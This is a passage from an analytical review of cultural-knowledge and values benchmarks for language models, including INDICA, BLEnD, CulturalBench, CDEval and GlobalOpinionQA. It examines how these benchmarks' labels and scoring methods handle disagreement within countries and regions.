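| Where the scenario was set | Would follow the norm themselves | Thought most people would consider the norm appropriate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 66.0% | 69.3% | 80–81% |
| Nearby country | 74.5% | 77.7% | 89–91% |
| Distant country | 79.3% | 73.9% | 88–89% |

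This kind of evidence was missing from the case against NormAd. If one person in five gives the less common answer about their own country, a single label leaves out a sizeable minority. Annotators might not have revealed the problem, since about 74% of items with an 80/20 split would pass a filter that requires at least four of five annotators to agree.

The scenarios also show that people can recognise a norm without wanting to follow it. At most 20% of the Brazilians asked about the queue would have gone ahead, although 60–80% thought most people would consider doing so appropriate. In a scenario about an Indian family meal, half would have used whichever hand was convenient, while three-quarters agreed on what was appropriate. NormAd would record only the answer about what is appropriate, and a chatbot that treated that answer as what Brazilians want would often be wrong.

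### Why people might agree less about home

Borah and colleagues suggest that people see more variety in their own group than in others, and find local norms more negotiable because they know them well. That is plausible, but the study's design allows for less interesting explanations.

The survey told participants which option followed the local social or cultural expectation and which followed the character's personal preference. A Brazilian asked about visiting a home in Afghanistan may know nothing about the custom except which option the survey called expected, and choose that option out of politeness. Everyone else might do the same. The high agreement about foreign countries could therefore come from shared deference to the survey, and is weak evidence of whether Afghans agree.

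Some of the stated norms may also have been wrong. PACT kept NormAd's neutral stories, whose rules were unrelated to the events in them, and used GPT-4o to infer a likely norm for each. These stories made up 31% of the NormAd material. If any were among the 63 scenarios, locals could have noticed a doubtful norm that foreigners accepted. Some locals would then have rejected it while others went along with the survey, and their disagreement would look like a dispute over a real custom.

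Group size is another problem. Results for several scenarios move in steps of 20 percentage points, which suggests that some groups contained only five people. Small groups make agreement look higher than it is. If a population is evenly divided, agreement will average 69% in random groups of five and 75% in groups of two. Any difference in size between the groups judging local and foreign scenarios would therefore affect the comparison. The scenarios also differed, since only those set in the participants' five countries could count as local, and norms there may be looser.

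The study's regression analysis does not resolve this, because it predicts whether people choose the norm, not whether they agree with each other. The distance between the participant's country and the scenario's had a significant effect on what people said they would do, but not on what they thought was appropriate once the researchers corrected for multiple tests. A better comparison would give the same scenarios to equal groups of locals and foreigners, without telling them which option was the local custom.

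These objections mostly concern the comparison with foreign countries. The disagreement among locals is harder to dismiss, and it may be greater than the measured amount because small groups inflate agreement. It is unclear how much of this disagreement is about the norms themselves. Someone who declines a host's coffee to avoid caffeine late in the day may still fully accept that guests should drink it.

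Borah and colleagues also tested whether models reflect these divisions. They had each model answer as people of various ages, genders and countries, and checked whether its answers varied most on the scenarios that divided people most. The highest correlation was 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match. Although the small Qwen model often chose the majority's answer about what was appropriate, its rate of choosing the norm was further from the human rate than any other model's.

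The 0.24 probably understates how well models can estimate disagreement. The researchers measured how much a model's answers changed when it played different people, but did not ask it to estimate how many Brazilians would go ahead in the queue. If some groups had only five members, the human data are also noisy, which would lower the correlation even for a model that estimated exactly how divided each country was.

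## Everyday customs as quiz questions: CulturalBench, BLEnD and the Indian test INDICA

NormAd took its customs from a guide for Australians and had people check them afterwards. CulturalBench (Chiu and colleagues) and *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) started with people from the places concerned and asked about ordinary things, such as how to save a seat or what to buy from a street stall. Both normally had five people answer each question. They differ mainly in how they treated an answer that only one or two of the five gave.

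A country may also be too large a unit for such questions. INDICA, a test published in January 2026, divides India into five regions, and its results show how much disagreement remains when the unit is smaller.

### Several right answers in CulturalBench

The questions in CulturalBench began as people's own observations, such as that Singaporeans reserve a seat by leaving a packet of tissues on it. An AI helper turned each observation into a question with four options, and the contributor could edit it, try it on a language model and reword it to make it harder. Nobody could write more than seven questions, which limited any one person's influence. Contributors chose their own topics. Italians wrote 39% of their questions about food, while Israelis wrote more about religion.

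The five annotators who checked each question could tick one or more options, say they didn't know, or say the question had no correct answer. The last two choices help separate ignorance and bad questions from real differences. Of the 1,696 questions that passed the four-of-five rule, 142 have more than one correct answer. For example, a question about everyday utensils in China could have two, because Chinese people use both chopsticks and spoons.

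This allows for customs that exist side by side, but it does little to record disputes over customs. For two answers to get four votes each from five people, at least three people must tick both. Someone can tick both chopsticks and spoons without disagreeing with anyone. On last rites, the people who answer "the sons" and those who answer "sons and daughters alike" would mostly be different people, so the two answers could hardly both reach four votes.

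In the harder version of the test, a model must judge each of the four options true or false, and gets the point only if all four judgments are correct. If four annotators ticked one option and three ticked another, the second counts as false. A model that accepts the second option therefore gets no point for the question, even though most of the panel accepted that option too.

The questions with several correct answers revealed a weakness that single-answer questions would have hidden. The models that Chiu and colleagues tested averaged 49.6% on questions with one correct answer and 20.9% on those with several, while people's scores differed by only 6.1 percentage points between the two types. The researchers concluded that models tend to settle on one answer even where several are right. Developers who want models to recognise variety need more questions with several correct answers.

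They also found that a very simple program scored 40.4% on the easier, multiple-choice version, where guessing would score 25%. The program ignored the question and picked the option whose wording was most closely associated with the country's name. The correct answers evidently lean towards things people already connect with a country. That may be harmless, since chopsticks really are common in China, but it means a model can earn a good part of its score from stereotypes.

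Chiu and colleagues sometimes used groups smaller than a country. When a British or American question failed because most annotators lacked the knowledge, the team could give it to a more specific group, such as people living in Wales for a question about a Welsh custom. The recruitment platform offered such fine selection only for those two countries, and in Bangladesh it had fewer than 30 active annotators altogether. Questions that failed because annotators knew the custom but disagreed about it didn't get a second round and stayed out.

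### BLEnD keeps the votes

BLEnD uses the same 500 questions for every place. At least two people from each country or region proposed questions, and the team discarded those that could apply to only one place. The team told contributors to avoid questions with only two possible answers, and stereotypical topics such as who is more responsible for looking after children at home. The rule is understandable, but it steered contributors away from gender roles in the family, on which the Pew survey found Indians divided.

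Annotators answered in their own words and could give up to three answers. They were told that no answer was right or wrong. On street food in the United States, hot dogs got four votes, and hamburgers and tacos got one each. Across the benchmark, the most popular answer to a question got an average of 3.16 votes out of five. Many questions would therefore fail CulturalBench's four-vote rule, although people's answers vary more when they have no list to choose from.

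Myung and colleagues score models in two ways, one of which is a short-answer format that accepts any answer an annotator gave, so "tacos" scores the same as "hot dogs". This keeps every minority answer, but the score doesn't measure whether the model can identify which answer is more common.

In the multiple-choice format, the most popular answer is the gold label. The wrong options come from other countries, and the team removed any that resembled an answer from the country being asked about. A model asked about American street food should therefore never have to reject tacos. When answers tied for first place, the team wrote a separate version of the question for each. These steps are a simple way to avoid marking a minority answer wrong, and other developers could easily copy them. But the team also dropped questions where every answer had only one vote, which would include some of the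 most divided ones.

The published files give the number of votes for each answer. In Northern Nigeria, four of the five panel members named Eid as a holiday when families reunite and three named Christmas, so at least two must have named both. A multiple-choice question would keep only Eid as the answer, but a researcher can still find Christmas in the files. The counts don't show which answers came from the same person, so nobody can use them to check whether Christians and Muslims answered differently.

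Northern Nigeria, West Java in Indonesia and Assam in India are the three units in BLEnD that are smaller than a country. In each, the same five annotators answered every question, while 40 people shared the questions for Indonesia as a whole. All five annotators from Assam were women, and four had a master's degree. All five from West Java were under 30. A smaller unit can therefore have a less varied group of annotators than the country it belongs to.

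Panels like these make it hard to tell whether a region is more uniform than its country. The most popular answer averaged 3.18 votes in West Java and 3.20 in Indonesia, but the West Javanese annotators said "I don't know" almost twice as often. The team had only those five people to ask, so fewer votes were available for any answer. Among people who did answer, agreement may well have been higher in West Java. That could be because the region is more uniform or because the five annotators were young people with similar lives.

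### What INDICA's 39.4% measures

In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked directly whether Indians share their everyday customs. In each of five regions (North, South, East, West and Central), they recruited five people who had spent most of their lives there. All 25 used their own words to answer the same 611 questions on subjects such as gifts, festivals, food and traffic.

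If at least four of the five people in a region gave equivalent answers to a question, that answer became the region's gold label. Otherwise the region received "N/A". INDICA kept the 515 questions on which at least one region had a gold label.

The INDICA paper reports that "only 39.4% of questions" produced agreement across all five regions, and concludes that cultural common sense in India is mostly regional. But the 39.4% is 52 out of only the 132 questions on which every region had an internal consensus. Those 52 are about 10% of the benchmark's 515 questions. The paper's table of subjects uses this larger total, which is why its highest figure, for traffic and transport, is only 22.6%.

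Replacing 39.4% with 10% would make the regions look even more different, but that would be misleading too. Most of the other 90% are questions on which at least one region had no agreed answer to compare. The paper's totals divide the original 611 questions as follows:

| Result | Questions | Share of all 611 |
|---|---|---|
| Every region had a consensus, and all five matched | 52 | 8.5% |
| Every region had a consensus, but they did not all match | 80 | 13.1% |
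| Some regions had a consensus and others did not | 383 | 62.7% |
| No region had a consensus | 96 | 15.7% |

Only the second row covers questions on which all five regions had a settled custom and the customs were not all the same. On 78% of the questions, at least one region's panel failed to agree. Of the 3,055 question-region pairs, 1,425 (47%) ended without a consensus. The East reached a consensus on 45% of the questions and the West on 58%. The paper reports 54% and 69% because it leaves out the 96 questions on which no region reached a consensus.

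The researchers were also stricter about agreement between regions than within them. People within a region could agree by sharing one idea, even if some mentioned other things, but partial overlap between regions did not count. For example, when people were asked which fabrics are auspicious for celebrations, the answer from the North was "silk" and the answer from the South was "silk and cotton", which the researchers counted as disagreement. If five people in one region had given a mix of these two answers, the researchers would probably have recorded a consensus on silk.

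This choice had a large effect. GPT-4o first compared regions under a looser rule that accepted any shared idea, and judged that two regions matched in 88% of 2,197 comparisons. The researchers reduced this to 59%. The appendix reports that, of the 106 questions on which all five regions had an answer, GPT-4o found agreement on 75 and the researchers on 49. (These totals do not match the 52 out of 132 in the main text.) Madhusudan and colleagues say the model found too much agreement, and some of its matches were probably wrong. Still, using different standards within and between regions makes a region look more uniform inside and more distinct from its neighbours.

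Even under the strict rule, any two regions gave the same answer to 60% to 68% of the questions on which both had a consensus. Some differences are real, such as the games people named for the harvest festival: Jallikattu, a contest with bulls, in the South, and kite flying in Central India. Madhusudan and colleagues have good evidence that one answer for India will often be wrong, but much weaker evidence that one answer for each region will usually be right.

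### Why so many panels failed to agree

Some of the 1,425 failures probably occurred because participants didn't know the answer, not because they disagreed about the custom. For example, three of the five regions had no consensus on how people traditionally extract oil from seeds at home, and people who take online surveys may never have seen it done.

BLEnD allows a rough estimate of how many of these failures could come from participants not knowing the answer. Its annotators from Assam said "I don't know" about 13% of the time. If INDICA's participants did the same, and everyone who knew the answer agreed, about 14% of the panels would still fall short of four matching answers. That is less than a third of the actual failure rate. But the two tests asked different questions, and Assam's annotators were unusually well educated, so not knowing the answer could account for a considerably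 larger share of the failures.

The wording of the questions must explain some of the rest. One question covers both how pilgrims travel to pilgrimage sites and whether there are traditional routes or means of transport, so two people who know the same pilgrimage could answer different parts. Participants may also have been tired, since each filled in 41 forms that took 20 to 67 minutes apiece, or about 14 to 46 hours in total.

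Other failures reflect harmless variety. In the South and Central regions, people did not agree on how to signal silently that they are full after a meal, but few people would argue over which of the many ways is proper. Most of the examples in the paper ask what people commonly do, so probably only a minority of the failures involve contested customs. The gold labels don't show the proportion, because "N/A" may mean that people disagreed, misunderstood the question or had no idea.

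The choice of topics also kept some disputes out. The researchers took their subjects from the Outline of Cultural Materials, an anthropological catalogue with more than 700 subcategories, which is closer to Kroeber's lists of customs than to Geertz's account of the stolen sheep. Then, before any Indian had answered a question, they had GPT-4 propose topics within these subjects and told it to look for knowledge on which at least 70% of a cultural group would agree.

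For food, GPT-4's suggestions included taboos, gender-based practices and the link between social class and diet. The researchers chose staple foods, seasonal changes, recipes and cooking techniques instead. They wanted topics that could support at least 15 clear questions about everyday life, so they may not have been avoiding controversy. They also left out the catalogue's categories for marriage and family, which they mention as possible additions. One of their sample questions about funerals asks which gestures show respect for the dead, not who performs the rites.

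Caste and religion can still affect answers to the remaining questions. Another sample question is which meat, if any, features in most traditional dishes. Within one region, the answer may depend on whether a family is Hindu, Muslim or Christian, and among Hindus it often depends on caste. Madhusudan and colleagues analyse the answers only by region and leave religion, caste, gender and urban-rural differences to future work. Several questions cover men's and women's clothing separately, but the researchers don't compare the answers of male and female participants. They acknowledge that their participants may be more likely to speak English and be digitally connected than other Indians.

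This omission is more serious when a panel has five members. If four are Hindu and one is Muslim, the four can set the region's answer whatever the fifth says. The same is true if only one member is Dalit (from the castes once called "untouchable"), or if one lives in a village and the other four live in cities.

### Marking a model down for knowing more

In the version of the test reported in January 2026, eight models answered 1,630 questions, each about a named region. Gemini 3.0 Flash judged whether the answers were fully correct, partly correct or incorrect. These are the results for five of the models:

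| Model | Fully correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL | 20.9% | 61.3% | 17.8% |
| Grok-4 Fast | 19.6% | 65.8% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.6% | 67.6% | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.1% | 75.3% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 13.4% | 75.3% | 11.3% |

The abstract reports the share of fully correct answers, 13.4% to 20.9%, as the models' accuracy, which makes them sound almost ignorant of regional customs. But the model with the most fully correct answers also had the most incorrect ones, and the two with the fewest fully correct answers had the fewest incorrect ones. This is largely because the judge was told to rate an answer as partly correct at best if it contained anything beyond the gold label, even if the extra information was true. Of 100 partly correct answers from Claude that the researchers examined, 89 fell short only because they included extra information.

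Sometimes the extra information was about variation. One question asked whether pupils change classrooms between lessons, and the gold label was that they stay where they are. One model received half a point for answering that pupils usually stay, though in some secondary schools they move for specialised subjects. A benchmark meant to show that India isn't uniform shouldn't deduct marks for mentioning an exception, although there was some reason to penalise padding, since the models had been told to answer in one brief sentence.

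A second test checked whether models favour particular regions. It used 79 questions on which at least three regions had different answers and, without naming a region, asked models to choose the best answer for India. All eight models chose Central and North Indian answers more often than random choice would predict, and most chose Eastern and Western answers less often. Central answers made up 24.7% to 28.8% of the choices and Northern ones 22.4% to 26.1%. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that this is because Hindi dominates Indian text on the web, models process less common languages poorly, and Bollywood shapes the image of India, but they did not test these explanations.

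The tilt matters to someone in Kolkata who asks about "Indian" weddings and is told about another region's customs. But it is debatable whether a fair model would choose among the regions at random. The Hindi-speaking states have a large share of India's population, so a model that tried to give the most widespread custom might also favour them. Treating the regions equally is reasonable if the aim is to represent places, but less so if the aim is to represent people. The test also did not let models answer that the custom depends on the region, which would often have been the best reply.

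### Experts instead of panels

For IndQA, announced in November 2025, OpenAI instead recruited 261 experts, including journalists, linguists, artists and scholars, who wrote 2,278 questions in 12 languages. Each question has weighted criteria and an ideal answer, which the experts also wrote. Other experts reviewed the material until they approved it. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets.

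For a question on last rites, an expert could give points for explaining the traditional role of sons, mentioning that some daughters now light the pyre, and not presenting either custom as universal. A longer answer covering these points would then score higher, whereas it would probably have lost marks under INDICA.

Very few people decide whether the criteria include such things. IndQA covers ten subjects in each of its languages, so if its experts were spread evenly, there would be about two for each subject in each language. OpenAI's examples are distinguished people, including a Telugu actor with more than 750 films, a chess grandmaster and a professor who studies Odisha's temples. They surely know more about their fields than five online survey workers, but a temple scholar's knowledge of a ritual is different from a villager's experience of being kept out of it. One of the experts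 is a Tamil writer who campaigns for caste equality, so at least one had reason to raise such matters.

OpenAI kept only questions that most of its own models failed, which may also have favoured disputed ones. If an expert's criteria reflected one side of a dispute and the models gave the other, the models would fail and the question would stay. OpenAI's rule could therefore keep disputed questions and hide the dispute, whereas CulturalBench's tends to remove them. Measuring how often this happened would require showing the criteria to other Indians with different backgrounds.

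IndQA mostly divides India by language, so in some places its units are smaller than INDICA's regions. In South India, for example, it separates Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam. But it covers only ten of India's 22 official languages, leaving out Urdu and Assamese, among others. Language is also a poor guide to caste, since people of every caste in a village may speak the same language.

### Would smaller units help?

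Smaller units help when the people who differ live in different places. People in Wales can answer questions that people in England can't, and a separate answer for South India keeps Jallikattu, which a single national answer of kite flying would leave out. A company that serves users all over India has good reason to want these improvements.

INDICA already has the answers needed to measure the improvement. Drawing one participant from each region would give 3,125 possible mixed panels for each question, and applying the same four-of-five rule would show how often these panels agree. If they agreed much less often than the 53% for regional panels, dividing the country would have removed a good deal of disagreement. If the figures were close, most of the disagreement would lie within the regions.

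Grouping people by caste, gender and town or country, as well as by region, would capture more of the variation in customs. Five regions, four broad caste groups, two genders and two types of place make 80 groups, or 400 people at five per group. Paying them INDICA's rate of $8 an hour would cost roughly $44,000 to $147,000, which a large AI company could easily afford. Recruiting them would be harder, because villagers who don't speak English are unlikely to be on an international survey platform.

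Even then, each group would have one answer, and four people could still overrule the fifth. This already happens with regions in INDICA, which replaced a single answer for India with one for each region and dropped the answers of every panel that didn't agree. BLEnD does more for a minority by publishing the votes, which is much simpler and works for a group of any size.

Some disagreements do not follow geographical or social boundaries. In the Pew survey, men and women gave similar answers about last rites. A brother and sister may disagree over who should light their father's pyre even though they share a region, language, religion, caste and home.

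## Country averages: Hofstede's dimensions and GlobalOpinionQA

A panel of five people cannot show how divided a country is. A national survey comes much closer because a thousand or more people answer the same question, and several research teams have built tests for language models from such surveys. How much disagreement a test keeps depends on which numbers its developers take from the survey. Tests based on Hofstede's dimensions use one average per country, while GlobalOpinionQA, which Anthropic released in 2023, uses the share of people who chose each answer.

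### Six numbers for each country

In the late 1960s Geert Hofstede worked for IBM, which was surveying its staff around the world about their jobs. He later analysed about 117,000 of the questionnaires and found that the answers to certain questions differed systematically between countries. His book *Culture's Consequences* (1980) scored 40 countries on four dimensions. He added two more later, one of them from the World Values Survey, for which social scientists interview a nationally representative sample of at least 1,200 adults in each country. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) used the scores below in *CDEval*, a test of language models.

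| Dimension | What a high score is meant to show | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | People with little power accept that power is unequal | 40 | 35 | 80 |
| Individualism | People act as individuals more than as members of groups | 60 | 79 | 43 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | People dislike the unexpected and the unfamiliar | 46 | 65 | 30 |
| Masculinity | People prize achievement, assertiveness and material success | 62 | 66 | 66 |
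| Long-term orientation | People give weight to the future in what they do now | 50 | 57 | 77 |
| Indulgence | Social norms leave people free to satisfy their desires | 68 | 40 | 24 |

The power distance index combines employees' answers to questions about how often employees are afraid to disagree with their managers, how their own boss makes decisions, and what kind of boss they would prefer. Hofstede grouped these questions because their country averages rose and fell together. The scores place countries relative to one another, so a 40 for the United States does not mean that 40% of Americans accept inequality.

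### IBM staff as a stand-in for a nation

The management scholar Brendan McSweeney published the best-known attack on this method in 2002. He pointed out that some of the national samples were very small, despite the large total. IBM had surveyed fewer than 200 people in 15 of the countries, and its first survey in Pakistan had reached only 37. Hofstede saw an advantage in surveying a single company, because differences between people with the same employer and similar jobs were likely to be national. McSweeney replied that this would follow only if IBM had the same company culture everywhere and each occupation had the same culture worldwide. He also argued that 37 employees could represent Pakistan only if Pakistanis already shared a culture, which was what the study was supposed to find out. Other critics have objected to the survey's probable Western, male and managerial bias, according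 to *The ecological fallacy in national culture research*.

Hofstede (2002) replied that McSweeney had picked over the IBM data and ignored evidence that other data showed the same differences between countries. The first of that evidence came from a business school in Lausanne, where Hofstede taught while on leave from IBM. He gave some of the IBM questions to managers from other companies, and their country averages resembled IBM's. In his reply, he also conceded that some people had taken his concepts further than he thought wise, and wrote that "at times my supporters worry me more than my critics".

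This is a good answer to the charge that the differences came from IBM, although managers on a course in Switzerland are not representative of their countries either. It does not answer McSweeney's point about sharing, because two samples can produce the same average for Pakistan even when people within each sample disagree widely.

### How much nationality explains

Researchers can measure this by dividing the variance, or spread, in people's answers into parts between and within countries. McSweeney (2013) quotes Hofstede's own calculation that nationality accounted for 4.2% of the total. He also cites a review by Daphna Oyserman and colleagues, who put the figure for individualism at 1.2%. Vas Taras, Piers Steel and Bradley Kirkman pooled 558 studies that had used Hofstede's framework and found a larger share, with about 20% of the variation between countries and 80% within them. Ronald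 Fischer and Shalom Schwartz compared three large surveys, including the World Values Survey, and found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. Only values concerning conformity appeared to be shared by people within a country but not by people elsewhere.

The estimates differ partly because the studies asked different questions. They also count careless or misunderstood answers as variation within countries, which makes nationality look less important than it is. But even with the larger estimate, scores from different countries overlap a great deal. Suppose one person is picked at random from a country one standard deviation above the average for all countries, and another from a country one standard deviation below it. If nationality explains 4.2% of the variance and the answers follow a bell curve, the person from the higher-scoring country will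 have the higher score about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If nationality explains 20%, the figure is 76%.

Michael Minkov and Hofstede reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They used the World Values Survey to compare 299 regions in 28 countries, and found that regions overwhelmingly grouped with others in the same country. Regions on either side of a border seldom grouped together, even where the two countries had much in common. They took this as evidence that national culture is a meaningful idea.

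Both findings can be true. Averaging the answers of several hundred people cancels most of the differences between them and leaves whatever they have in common, even if that is small. National averages can therefore be real, stable and useful for comparing countries, yet predict any one person's answers poorly. INDICA's regional panels had five members each, so disagreement among those members is not evidence against Minkov and Hofstede, who compared much larger groups.

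The ecological fallacy is treating a pattern among group averages as a pattern among individuals. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic example in 1950. In the 1930 census, American states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, although immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the country. Immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born were well educated.

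Hofstede's dimensions are open to the same mistake. Answers to the three power distance questions correlate across countries but not across individuals, so a person who fears the boss need not also prefer an autocratic one. Brewer and Venaik (2012), in *On the misuse of national culture dimensions*, conclude that the dimensions of Hofstede and of a later project called GLOBE do not exist at the level of individuals, and complain that researchers and teachers still apply them to individuals. A language model that fills in a questionnaire is a single respondent, not a country, so giving it a power distance score requires an argument that the dimension means something for a single respondent. The tests described next do not provide one.

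### Giving a model a nationality

Wang and colleagues thought that earlier tests, which used Hofstede's own 24 questions, were too short for comparing models. They had GPT-4 write new questions for each dimension in seven areas of life, such as family and work, and research students in their group checked and revised them. This produced 2,953 questions with two options each. In one, a model chooses how to handle a disagreement with a team leader. Conforming because leaders have more experience counts towards high power distance, while debating the point counts towards low power distance.

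CDEval has neither votes nor correct answers, although AlKhamissi and colleagues list it among the benchmarks that use majority votes as correct answers. It loses disagreement when its questions are written, because each question offers only the two ends of a scale. Neither option fits someone who would argue with a young team leader but defer to an old one.

CDEval puts each question to a model in three wordings, with the options in both orders. The model's score on a dimension is the weighted share of its answers that lean towards the high end. GPT-4 scored 0.24 on power distance, and the Chinese model Baichuan2-13B scored 0.54. Wang and colleagues did not put the questions to people. They divided Hofstede's country scores by 100 and calculated the similarity between a country and a model over the six dimensions:

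similarity = 1 / (1 + √(sum of the squared differences))

By this measure GPT-3.5 was more similar to the United States than to Germany or China, whether the questions were in English, German or Chinese. The paper reports a similarity to the United States of 0.78 in English, but the averages in its appendix give 0.69.

Suppose a model never took a side and scored 0.5 on every dimension. The same formula would give it a similarity of 0.79 to the United States, 0.71 to Germany and 0.65 to China. It would seem American because the United States lies nearer the middle of Hofstede's scales than the other two. The similarity score is therefore poor evidence for the conclusion, though the conclusion may well be right, since GPT-3.5 did lean strongly on some dimensions and other researchers have found a Western tilt by other methods. The score also treats Hofstede's index, which ranks countries,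 as comparable to the model's score, which is a share of choices.

The neutral model is plausible. Wang and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a sample of 60 questions without the options, and in five-sixths of its replies it discussed both sides and preferred neither. The two-option format produced a measurable leaning in a model that usually described the disagreement. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports a related problem with models that answer on behalf of particular countries. Their scores for all the countries were close together, near the middle of almost every dimension.

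In *LLM-GLOBE*, Karinshak, Hu and colleagues (2024) instead used GLOBE's nine dimensions, which come from a survey of 17,370 managers in 62 societies. They gave four Chinese and four American models the survey's 75 statements to rate, and 900 open questions, such as whether bonuses should depend on merit. The ratings are hard to interpret. In the example they print, 1 means "strongly agree" and 7 means "strongly disagree", yet they treat 7 as a high level of the dimension and report that the numbers needed no further processing. If they did not reverse such items, a model that strongly agreed with a statement would have received a low score for it. Karinshak and colleagues preferred the open questions because some models seemed to give high or low ratings whatever the subject.

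A jury of four models, two American and two Chinese, scored the open answers from 1 to 7. Two of the jurors, GPT-4 and Ernie 4.0, were also among the eight models tested, so they scored their own answers too. To weight the jurors' scores, Karinshak and colleagues had English- and Chinese-speaking people rate 216 answers and settle their differences by discussion, then fitted a regression to two-thirds of these ratings. The regression gave GPT-4 a weight of 0.62 and Claude 0.43, but gave the Chinese jurors, Ernie and Qwen, −0.02 and 0.01. The weighted scores therefore depended almost entirely on the American models, although the jury had been chosen to represent both countries. These scores closely matched the human ratings on the remaining answers, so the weights may be the most accurate ones available. But the human raters' discussion had already removed any difference between the two language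 groups, and the paper reports only the agreed ratings.

On pride in and loyalty to one's own group, American managers in the GLOBE survey scored higher than Chinese managers (5.77 versus 5.09), but American models scored lower than Chinese models (4.51 versus 5.10). Surprisingly, the models fitted the familiar contrast between individualist Americans and collectivist Chinese better than the managers did.

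### What GlobalOpinionQA keeps

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) recorded how people in each country divided on survey questions, instead of reducing the country to a position on a scale. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. One asks whether men make better business executives than women, and another asks whether employers should put citizens before immigrants when jobs are scarce.

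The team tested a single Anthropic model in three ways. They asked the questions as written, asked how someone from a named country would answer, and asked the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish. Each time they compared the probability the model gave to each option with the share of people in a country who had chosen it.

The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon distance. If P is the country's distribution of answers, Q is the model's and M is the average of the two, the calculation is:

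divergence = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

similarity = 1 − √divergence

Durmus and colleagues take the square root of the divergence to get a distance, subtract that distance from 1, and average the results over all the questions for which they have data.

Suppose a country splits 55/45 between answers A and B. These are the results for four possible models, with logarithms to base 2:

| Model's probabilities for A and B | Picks the majority answer? | Distance | Similarity |
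|---|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | Yes | 0 | 1.00 |
| 100/0 | Yes | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 45/55 | No | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0/100 | No | 0.59 | 0.41 |

A benchmark that scored only the majority answer would give the first two models full marks and the last two zero. The formula separates the first from the second, whose divergence of 0.27 gives a distance of 0.52. (With natural logarithms the distance would be 0.43, but the order of the four models would not change.) When a country is almost evenly divided, the formula also ranks a model that narrowly favours the minority answer far ahead of one that puts all its probability on the majority answer.

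Durmus and colleagues describe averaging people's answers within a country as a simplifying assumption, and admit that it "is unclear what to do when people within a country have dissenting opinions". That undersells their design a little, because the 45% still includes the dissenters, whereas a test with one gold label would have dropped them.

However, the formula would give the same result whether the 45% were mostly women, mostly one religious minority, or one member of nearly every household. It also treats each question separately, so it cannot show which opinions people hold together or what reasons they give. Researchers with access to the individual responses could recover some of this, and cultural consensus theory is one way to look for groups within the World Values Survey. Averaging over all the questions then hides even the split on each one. Two countries can have the same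 similarity to a model even if the model is too certain about one and gets the majority answer wrong for the other.

The percentages also mean different things. A country's 45% is the share of people who chose an option, while a model's 45% is the probability that it chooses that option when asked for its own answer. Training a model to be helpful tends to concentrate that probability on one option, so a model that could accurately describe how Turks are divided might still put 99% on a single answer.

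### Speaking for Russians

With the questions as written, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. On some questions, its answers resembled nobody's. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

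Naming a country moved the model's answers towards that country's on average, but sometimes the model did this by exaggerating. When asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, about 31% of Russians called it unacceptable, almost the same share as in the United States, and 42% called it acceptable. When the model was asked to answer as a Russian, it put 73.9% on "unacceptable" and 0.5% on "acceptable", and explained that Russians hold conservative views on sexuality. A benchmark that checked only whether the answer had become "more Russian" might have counted this as cultural adaptation, even though the model had replaced divided opinion with a stereotype. The error is visible in GlobalOpinionQA because it keeps the share of respondents who chose each answer.

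Translating the questions did not make the model's answers resemble the opinions of people who speak the language. Its answers in Russian stayed closer to American, Canadian and some European opinion than to Russian opinion.

Sometimes a model's written answer mentioned disagreement that its chosen option left out. When asked how a Chinese person would answer a question about freedom in the United States, the model chose "does not respect personal freedoms" and added that not every Chinese citizen would say so. The addition could not affect the score, because the formula uses only the probabilities of the options.

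### Answers that depend on the format

All these tests assume that a model's answers reflect something stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, checked this with five models and 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number, neither of which should matter. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 15 countries in their data typically differed by 0.114. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that.

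Durmus and colleagues had also shuffled the options and found that their main conclusions hardly changed. The two results are compatible, since a broad pattern over thousands of questions can hold despite noise that would make a claim about one model and one country unreliable.

Khan and colleagues also tried to make models answer like people from each of the 15 countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. With prompts optimised by a program, the figure was 1.94. They concluded that people from another country are a better guide to a country's views than a model told to represent it. This comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because GlobalOpinionQA contains only national totals. The models were therefore compared with averages, which lie close together for the same reason that Minkov and Hofstede's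 regions grouped so neatly. A real Russian who filled in the questionnaire would also be some distance from the Russian average. A fairer test would compare models with individual respondents.

Khan and colleagues' case study on forced choices is more convincing. Earlier researchers had reported that GPT-4o valued lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues asked it to choose which of two people from different countries to save, and it showed similar preferences when it had to favour one. When they added the option "no preference", it chose that in every comparison. CDEval's questions also offer only two options, so the preferences it measures may likewise result from forcing a choice.

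Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, a study from August 2026, tried to put a number on the problem. They gave 12 models ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, on subjects such as trust, God, abortion and national pride. Researchers use these ten to place countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

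ratio = (spread over repeated runs + spread over 30 prompts) / spread between models

The prompts differed in tone and in how they described the respondent, for example as "an average human being" or "a typical person". The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 valid cases (42%). Changing the tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries.

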